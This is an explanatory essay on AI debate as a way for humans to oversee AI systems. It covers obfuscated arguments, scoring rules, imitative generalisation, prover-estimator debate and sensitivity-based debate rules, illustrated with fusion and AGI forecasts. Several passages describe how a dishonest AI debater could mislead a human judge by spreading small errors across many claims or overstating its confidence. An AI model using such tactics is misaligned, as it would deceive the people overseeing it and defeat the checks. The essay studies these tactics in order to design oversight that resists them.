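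### Thirty claims and a four-point disagreement

Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of some honest arguments as trees, with each claim resting on the claims below it. The tree already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

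Such small disagreements can decide the whole debate. If a dishonest debater gave each of 30 independent claims a 96% chance of being true, and the conclusion needed all of them, it would have a 29% chance of being sound:

0.96³⁰ = 0.29

Most of the real disagreements were smaller than four points, but the complete arguments would also have been longer. If an argument has sixty independent claims and each is 98% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 30%.

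In these debates, as in a shaded forecast, small disagreements add up even though no single one looks important. But an obfuscated argument contains at least one false step. If one of 30 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a one in three chance of finding it, and a judge who checks them all will find it. Checking each step of a shaded forecast separately may never expose the shading, because none of the steps is false.

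Barnes and colleagues had described a case between the two, in which the debaters dispute a count too large for either to do exactly. The dishonest debater's total is slightly too high, and the excess is spread over the parts. Each time the debaters narrow the dispute, the honest one has to guess which half to challenge and gives up the chance to catch errors in the other. They probably end on a part where the claim is correct. If the total is too high by three and there are 1,000 small parts, at least 997 can be exactly right. A forecast is worse in this respect, because a debater can make every probability slightly too high.

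### Scoring a claim of 99.99%

Honest debaters are often unsure, so the rules have to let them state probabilities. But if the judge only picks a winner, training debaters to win would teach them to exaggerate their confidence. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. When the claim turns out to be true, 99.99% looks like the better answer, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

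Their repair is to use a proper scoring rule and train the debaters to maximise their average score. They chose a logarithmic rule, under which a debater's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be the case. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then

- gains ln(0.9999 / 0.98) = 0.020 if the claim is true
- loses ln(0.02 / 0.0001) = 5.30 if it is false
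- loses 0.02 × 5.30 − 0.98 × 0.020 = 0.086 on average

So the exaggeration pays off slightly in 49 debates out of 50, and the remaining one costs more than all those gains together.

The same rule shows why judges needed to be so confident. Suppose the honest debater assigns a claim a probability of 99.9% and the opponent assigns it 96%. The honest debater comes out ahead only if the judge thinks the claim is at least 98.9% likely. If the honest debater says 99.99%, the threshold rises to 99.3%. Someone who knows little physics can rarely tell a 97% claim from a 99% one.

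The scoring rule does less to discourage shading a forecast than to discourage claiming near-certainty. Reporting 85% when the true probability is 90% adds an average penalty of 0.011, about an eighth of the penalty for reporting 99.99% when the true probability is 98%.

A scoring rule needs an answer to score against. In a physics debate, the judge may be able to supply one by deciding whether the last claim is true, but nobody can do that yet in the fusion debate. The judge could instead score the debaters against its own probability, but then a debater who expects the judge to settle on 0.85 does best by reporting 0.85, even if it believes the probability is 0.90.

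*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol that can check some probabilities without waiting for an outcome. It treats human judgement as partly random, so a debater might claim that a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding a study's methods sound. If the opponent disputes the number, the judge can collect more reviewers' opinions until the share is clear. This doesn't work for the probability of a single future event. Asking 200 engineers whether a fusion plant will sell power by 2036 would show how many expect it to, but they could all be wrong.

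### Claims that can't both be true

Another difficulty arises when answers depend on one another. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with claims A and B, which together would prove it. The honest debater knows that they can't both be true but doesn't know which one is false. Giving each a 50% chance of being true is reasonable, but a judge who then treats them as independent will give the false conclusion a 25% chance of being right.

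Barnes and Christiano solve this by having both debaters answer each question assuming the author's earlier answers were correct. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true. The product correctly gives a zero chance that both are true.

The conditional rule also works for longer arguments, at least in theory. If exactly one of 30 claims is false and nobody knows which, each has a 29/30 chance of being true, and multiplying those chances gives 36%. Under the conditional rule, each chance assumes the earlier claims are true, so the chances fall from 29/30 to 28/29 and eventually to 1/2 and zero, which makes the product zero. The honest debater has now stated its position correctly. But if the judge checks the last claim, it will turn out to be true 29 times out of 30, because the false one is usually earlier. Barnes and Christiano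 therefore say that their improved rules don't solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

Each step of a forecast should be conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose the fusion sceptic thinks that any design big enough to produce surplus electricity will take too long to build. Considered separately, it might give a surplus and quick construction a 50% chance each, but it would give quick construction no chance if the design produces a surplus. To assess that zero, the judge would want to know how long such designs take to build, but none has been built yet. The judge could only examine the engineering reasons for the supposed trade-off between power and construction speed.

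### Knowledge that doesn't come from an argument

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to the difference between knowing something through step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or calculation, and knowing it by generalising from many examples. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning. They think there are far more questions on which an expert can justifiably be 90% confident than questions on which the expert could, in a reasonable time, write an argument that justifies the same confidence to a layperson.

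A physicist may know from experience that thinking about energy usually gives the right answer to a certain kind of problem and that adding up forces tends to get messy. Barnes told Filan that a debater could, in principle, state how many times a rule of thumb like this had worked in each half of its training examples and invite the opponent to dispute either count. But a debater that learns efficiently won't remember how the rule performed on each example.

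A good forecaster's judgement seems to rest mostly on generalising from data. Multiplying the probabilities of the five fusion steps is reasoning that the judge can check. Assigning the first step a probability of 0.70, or deciding that a fusion plant is more like a gas plant than a nuclear one, depends on experience with other cases. Tetlock's proliferation experts forecast well without anyone asking them for an argument. Language models also learn from huge numbers of examples. The small model in the basketball test was poor at predicting which facts its own forecasts would depend on.

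A forecaster can turn some of its experience into claims about the past that the judge can look up, such as the base rate of late openings among large energy projects. But it may also be weighing dozens of things it has never put into words. If the rules require debaters to break a forecast into steps, even an honest debater may have to invent steps that weren't the source of its forecast. The opponent could then refute one without giving the judge any good reason to doubt the original forecast.

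### Learning the prior

Christiano proposed supervising this kind of knowledge with a method called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation. A prior is what someone considers plausible before seeing the data. Barnes explains a simplified version of the method in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the labelled photographs are standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. A model could label the first set perfectly by learning either that a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf or that a husky is any dog in a picture with white at the bottom. A person who has never heard of huskies would still find the first rule much more plausible.

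The method therefore searches for a set of written instructions, *z*, that people find plausible and that also helps them to label the known examples. It looks for the *z* with the highest total of

log prior(z) + the sum of log P(correct label given the photograph and z)

Nobody could read every possible set of instructions, so models imitate people's judgements during the search. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns to imitate their answers.

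For forecasting, the examples could be past questions with known answers, and *z* could be a handbook of trends, base rates and rules of thumb. Suppose one handbook says that big energy projects usually open late, and another says that projects announced in even-numbered months usually open late. People using the sensible handbook give every actual outcome a probability of 0.70, and people using the odd one, by luck, give 0.72. Over 50 questions, the odd handbook gains an advantage of 50 × ln(0.72 / 0.70) = 1.4. But if people considered the sensible one 1,000 times as plausible beforehand, it starts with an advantage of ln(1,000) = 6.9 and still wins easily. The odd handbook would need to keep doing this much better for about 245 questions to catch up, and by then people should probably take its rule seriously.

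Debaters could then argue before the judge about whether a passage in the handbook is plausible and how well it predicts past cases, without having to prove each step of a forecast for 2036. The handbook could be far too long for the judge to read, because the debaters would quote only the relevant parts. And since people have to make their predictions from the handbook, a model couldn't do well by supplying an appealing explanation while using different knowledge to forecast.

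Searching through long texts is hard, and some knowledge may not fit into words. Barnes suggests letting *z* include a neural network with notes on what its parts do, but people would still need to understand the network well enough to tell whether the notes were right. She calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and told Filan that no version they had in mind seemed likely to work as it stood.

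Long horizons add a further difficulty because, if most of the past questions were settled within months, a forecast for 2050 is unlike the cases the method learned from. The method relies on people to judge which lessons from short-term questions will still hold, and they have few long-term results to test that judgement against. It would make the forecaster's assumptions easier to inspect, but people could approve a bad assumption because they share it.

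### Whether a judge could recognise these arguments

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might again be intuitive. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may sense that an approach is needlessly messy without being able to show a layperson why.

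Others hope that such arguments are possible only in particular circumstances that people can learn to recognise. To hide the error, a debater has to spread the doubt over many claims so that each is only slightly doubtful. This is easy with the factors of a huge number, but it may be difficult in many subjects, and people may be able to tell when it is. A long false story is also hard to keep consistent. Nobody has shown that this holds for most subjects, and rules of thumb learned from many examples remain a difficult case.

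*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one possible test. When a debater breaks a problem into parts, the opponent may give the debater related problems to see whether it can solve problems of that type. The opponent would try to build each test problem around a solution it already knows, even if such problems are normally too hard for either side to solve. The post gives examples where this works and others where it fails.

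A version of this test for forecasts could use past cases. If the optimist gives a finished fusion plant a 0.90 chance of connecting to the grid, the opponent could describe 100 finished power plants without naming them and ask for the probability that each one connected. If those probabilities matched what happened, that would be some reason to trust the 0.90, provided the optimist couldn't recognise the plants from its training data. The opponent couldn't test the net-energy step this way, because no fusion company has yet completed it.

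## Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

In the physics debates at OpenAI, the honest debater had to find the flaw in the other side's argument, and sometimes couldn't. Barnes and Christiano suggested that people may only be able to trust a large argument if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw. Researchers have since designed debate rules that put more of the burden on whoever proposes the argument. Under these rules, a debater may lose with a correct argument if one small error could overturn it, as is the case with a long chain of forecast steps.

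### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 and corrected their paper in July 2026. One debater, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to claims, not find errors.

Suppose the prover claims that a piece of software works. The debate then goes like this:

1. The estimator gives the probability that the claim is true, say 30%.
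2. The prover says whether that number is too low, too high or about right. Here it says "too low".
3. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims, for example about how the software behaves in particular tests.
4. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
5. If these probabilities imply a higher figure than 30% for the main claim, the prover gains points on average. If they imply a lower one, it loses points.
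6. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that sub-claim.

After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge decides whether the last claim is true. The prover gains if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction the prover named.

If the probabilities for the parts imply 80%, the prover gains an average of 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The estimator can avoid this loss by rating the parts low enough to imply 30%. But if the software works and the argument is good, at least one of those ratings must be far too low. The prover picks that part, and the estimator faces the same problem when the part is broken down further. Later rounds are worth more points, so an honest prover ends with a net gain once the estimator contradicts itself or the judge rules against it.

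A dishonest prover might offer 30 sub-claims of which exactly one is false, though neither debater knows which. As before, the estimator can give each an overall probability of 29/30 and still rule out all 30 being true. The prover must now say which of these probabilities is wrong. If it picks one at random and says "too low", it gains 1/30 in 29 cases out of 30 and loses 29/30 in the other, so it gains nothing on average and the estimator wins.

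Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that knows the answer to every sub-claim and has a stable argument can secure a small positive reward against any estimator, however powerful. They also prove that, against a prover that sometimes lies, some estimator can keep the average reward close to that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. That estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more. This second result holds even when the prover's arguments are unstable, so instability makes the method less useful but does not reward lying.

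These guarantees have limits. The guarantee against lying holds on average over many questions. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because the construction uses the true answers. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split. In a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two must have similar knowledge, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't handle.

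Training has not yet produced the behaviour the theory predicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained provers and estimators on multiple-choice questions about long passages, using language models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%.

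Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and say that model size alone doesn't explain the result. Their experiment can't settle that, since even the eight-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards and was trained for only 120 iterations.

### Stability and the correction

The honest prover needs a stable argument because the estimator could otherwise win by slightly misstating each probability. Suppose nine sub-claims are all true and the conclusion needs every one of them. If the estimator gives each a 90% chance, multiplying the nine numbers gives the conclusion just 39%, yet the prover can't point to an error larger than ten points in any sub-claim.

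A decomposition is stable to degree ρ if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' probabilities can move the conclusion's probability by at most

ρ × ε

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. In the first version of the definition, each sub-claim's probability had to be within ε given any set of answers to the earlier sub-claims. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, meaning each sub-claim's overall chance of being true, without conditioning on the others.

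The difference can be large. The table shows the lowest probability an estimator can assign to a true conclusion while staying within ten points of the truth on each of nine true sub-claims.

| What the conclusion needs | Conditional errors limited to ten points | Marginal errors limited to ten points |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sub-claims | 39% | 10% |
| At least five of the nine | 99.9% | 82% |

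If only the marginal errors are limited, the estimator's mistakes can still be correlated. In the top row, its estimates can imply that at most one sub-claim is ever false, so nine 10% chances of failure add up to 90%. In the bottom row, they can imply that sub-claims fail in groups of five, just enough to overturn the majority. The conclusion's probability moves by 90 points in the top row and 18 in the bottom row, so ρ is 9 and 1.8 respectively.

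Before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one in which someone who gives each sub-claim 90% should give the conclusion, say, 95%. No argument can guarantee this under the corrected definition, because all the sub-claims might fail together one time in ten. Errors can now grow from one level to the next, which lowers the honest prover's guaranteed reward. Over *d* levels, the corrected proof guarantees a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where the last round is worth up to 1. With three levels, that is about 1/10 when ρ is 1.8 and 1/6,561 when ρ is 9.

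The correction matters for forecasts because forecasters usually write them as conditional steps. In the chain of ten steps, a debater who gives each step a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.90 is off by five points per step, but puts the overall probability of completing the tenth step at 20% instead of 35%. A judge who has confirmed that every conditional probability is accurate to within five points therefore hasn't shown that the overall probabilities are that accurate.

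A large error in a conditional probability can also have little effect on the forecast. Suppose parliament is 98% likely to fund the rail line, and a debater is off by 50 points on the probability that private investors would build it if parliament refused. That error moves the forecast by only one point, because a refusal is only 2% likely.

To apply the corrected test, a judge therefore has to work out each stage's overall probability first. The corrected definition also allows for errors that share a cause, such as too much faith in fusion engineers.

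### Testing the argument before checking its parts

Li and colleagues published simpler rules in October 2026. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. It loses if a combining rule that everyone accepted at the start doesn't turn those answers into the prover's conclusion. The challenger then measures how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the prover's answer is right.

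The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a group of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. Give every sensitive block *B* a weight w(B) of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

ρ = maximum of Σ w(B), where the weights of the blocks containing each sub-claim add up to at most 1

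This is the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability. A standard result about such problems gives another way to calculate it. We instead give each sub-claim a weight t, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is also ρ.

The challenger picks each sub-claim with probability t/ρ, its weight divided by the total weight. If the prover's conclusion is false, the answers it got wrong must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which answers are wrong.

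If a conclusion requires nine sub-claims to all be true, reversing any one of them overturns it, so each is a sensitive block on its own. All nine can have a weight of 1, so ρ is 9. A prover that hides one false claim among them has a 1/9 chance of being caught in a single round.

Now suppose the conclusion needs a majority of the nine, and the prover marks six as true. The conclusion is false only if at least two of those six are false. Each of the six gets a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 3. If the conclusion is false, a claim picked at random from the six is false with a probability of at least 1/3.

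| Rule for nine sub-claims | Marked true | False ones needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Chance a lie survives ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 9 | 1 | 9 | at least 11% | up to 31% |
| Majority | 5 | 1 | 5 | at least 20% | up to 11% |
| Majority | 6 | 2 | 3 | at least 33% | up to 2% |
| Majority | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | at least 43% | up to 0.4% |
| Majority | 9 | 5 | 1.8 | at least 56% | up to 0.03% |

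The majority rule helps only if the prover has more than a bare majority. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim rests on 50 of 99 published papers. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn the claim, so the challenger would have to check them all.

The number of runs needed rises quickly when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. Over *d* levels, the challenger catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels of nine sub-claims each, the argument has 729 leaf claims. If every claim above the leaves needs all nine of its sub-claims to be true, one run has at least a 1/729 chance of catching a false conclusion, and about 2,180 runs are needed to guarantee a 95% chance. Checking every leaf claim once would take less work. If each of those claims needs only a majority of its sub-claims to be true, and six are marked true, the chance per run is at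 least 1/27 and 80 runs are enough.

Better rules of the same general kind couldn't do much better. Li and colleagues prove that a checker with an error rate of at most *e* needs at least

(1 − 2e) × ρ^d

verdicts on leaf claims, if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaf claims are the same. With an error rate of 5%, that is at least 656 verdicts for the argument that needs every sub-claim and at least 25 for the majorities. This applies even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest challenger to help.

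The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can obtain verdicts but has no information about how people reach them. Li and colleagues think debate can go further only by relaxing this assumption, but they doubt that anyone could do so by writing out the rules that people's judgements follow.

These rules offer stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. But the honest prover still needs an argument below the sensitivity limit. If the limit is 4, a prover whose argument needs nine sub-claims loses before anyone checks them, even if all nine are true.

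### Chains and separate lines of evidence

A chain of ten yes-or-no steps has a sensitivity of 10, because a single failure stops the event. If nine independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, all nine succeed only 13% of the time. An argument built on separate lines of evidence can be much more stable. The majority of nine independent lines is right 98% of the time when each line is right 80% of the time.

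For example, we can replace the five steps of the fusion forecast with a list of findings. Suppose the optimist claims that a fusion plant has at least a 20% chance of selling electricity to a public grid by the end of 2036. Both debaters agree to accept the claim if at least five of these nine findings are true.

| Finding that a judge can check in December 2026 | True? |
|---|---|
| Three companies each have a plant due before 2036 | Yes |
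| At least one of them has two years or more to spare | Yes |
| Fusion companies have raised more than $10 billion | Yes |
| A US state has licensed a fusion plant | Yes |
| A fusion company has applied for a grid connection | Yes |
| Most nuclear reactors now under construction aren't behind schedule | Yes |
| A fusion machine has produced more electricity than it used | No |
| Helion met its 2024 target for net electricity | No |
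| More than half of signed grid agreements have led to working plants | No |

Six of the nine findings are true, so ρ is 3 and the sceptic has to overturn two of them to win. The judge could check all nine in an afternoon, but this argument is much less informative than the chain.

In the chain, some steps are essential. If no design can ever produce surplus electricity, the chance of selling any is zero, however much money the companies have raised. In the list, the fact that no machine produces surplus electricity counts as only one point against six on the other side.

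The rule also has no good justification. The same six findings could support a claim of at least 5% or at least 50%, and no record shows which threshold is right. Li and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires a way to verify that the rule gives the right answer, and nobody has one. The sceptic could also propose nine other findings, most of them discouraging, and the debaters would then have to argue about which list to use.

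Taking the median of several complete forecasts would still give a numerical forecast. The fusion debate produced forecasts of about 10%, 18%, 21%, 32% and 39%, using different grid records and ways of splitting the question, and their median is 21%. Taking the median is a kind of majority vote, because the median is at least 20% exactly when at least three of the five forecasts are.

However, the forecasts of 18%, 21% and 32% all use the optimist's figure of 0.70 for the first step, the chance that a design can produce surplus electricity. Halving that figure halves all three forecasts, and the median falls from 21% to about 10%. Because three of the five forecasts share this figure, an error in it can move the median almost as much as it would move the result of a single chain.

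Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument has a stable version if each judgement in it has enough independent evidence behind it. They adapt John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But their debate rules provide no way to check whether the evidence is independent. If the debaters create stability by voting and the votes share a hidden cause, the majority can be confidently wrong, so independence matters for safety as well as usefulness. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell if those pieces are independent.

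Even an argument with plenty of independent evidence may contain a fragile point, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects that most arguments in practice will. For example, a debater may have to define the question before presenting several kinds of evidence, and a mistake in the definition could ruin everything that follows. In the fusion debate, one such point was the decision to count only a plant that supplies more electricity than it draws. If the debaters had counted any sale of electricity, much of their evidence would have been about the wrong event.

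### Leaf claims without a verdict

All these guarantees assume that a human judge can eventually mark a leaf claim true or false. The assumption holds for present facts, such as whether a company has applied for a grid connection, but not for the claim that a finished plant has a 90% chance of connecting, which nobody can score in 2026.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's probabilities express uncertainty about questions the judge can answer. The rules would also work for forecasts if the debaters could wait for the outcome, but the judge must decide before any outcome exists. With outcomes available, the rules would penalize shading a probability more strongly than the Brier score does. Suppose the true chance of a step is 90% and the estimator says 85%. A prover that calls this "too low" gains 0.15 nine times in ten and loses 0.85 the other time, for an average gain of 0.05. The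 same error adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error, while the prover's gain grows in proportion to it.

A judge could instead say whether 90% seems reasonable. At best, the debate would then show what people would conclude if they examined the whole argument, which may differ from the true chance. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) similarly checks probabilities against human judgment, using the share of human raters who agree.

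That protocol defines stability in a way that suits forecasts better, because answers don't have to be true or false. The final probability can move by at most *K* times the largest error in any probability used to reach it. If a forecast multiplies ten probabilities and each rises from 90% to 91%, the forecast rises from 35% to 39%, about four times the change in each step. If it averages them instead, a one-point rise in each raises the forecast by one point. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with K², so a K of 4 requires about 16 times as many as a K of 1. A judge could apply this test to a forecast today, but it measures only how much errors would change the final probability, not how large the errors are.

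Human judges may also make the same mistake on many leaf claims. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people always rated claims with a positive tone as more probable. Irving called this a big issue and said people are especially prone to optimism about new safety schemes. Judges who are too hopeful about new technology would make a similar mistake on many of the fusion claims. Checking more claims at random wouldn't correct this, because the same bias would affect each verdict. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) covers a judge who occasionally gets a debate wrong, but errors that all point in the same direction are a harder problem for forecasts.

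### Whether fragile forecasts deserve to lose

Li and colleagues think people should distrust any argument that depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence and needs a fuzzy human judgement at each step. Researchers who combine many studies already do something similar when they remove one study at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds.

A more extreme example in the 2024 protocol is asking whether the number of people who answered "yes" in a survey of a large population is odd or even. This question is hardly worth asking because one mistaken answer would reverse the result, though it would barely change the average answer.

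The forecast of AGI by 2043 is less extreme, but it has the same weakness. Raising the typical probability of its ten conditions from 0.58 to 0.79 raises the forecast from 0.4% to 10%. No judge could reliably tell 0.58 from 0.79 for a condition such as "regulation doesn't derail progress". A debater who offers only this chain hasn't given the judge a good reason to believe 0.4%. But rejecting the argument doesn't show that the forecast is too low, so the other debater would still need a stable argument for a higher number.

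The rules also treat the two sides of a question unequally. If an event needs ten things to go right, someone who claims it will happen must defend all ten, which gives a sensitivity of 10. Someone who claims it won't happen can mark one step as false, which gives a sensitivity of only 1 because the challenger knows which answer to check. If an event could happen in any of ten ways, the side that says it will happen has the advantage. For example, a reactor will run for a year without melting its core only if every accident path stays closed, so an argument that lists those paths one by one would be very fragile even if its conclusion is true.

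The prover might find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, such as one based on a long operating record or several separate safety reviews. Barnes wrote in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could perhaps have used more independent evidence. But she also thought it was easy to find things a model might know without having a short, stable argument for them. Her example was a model that has learned two languages without ever seeing matching texts. Its knowledge of a word comes from patterns across a huge amount of text, and it may have no short way to justify a particular translation.

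A good forecaster's sense that a project will fail may come from experience in the same way. Barnes thought such cases might be rare, but nobody has measured how often true claims lack a stable argument. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, proposed measuring this by having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. The correct answer is known, but the debaters would have to argue from their sense of what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.
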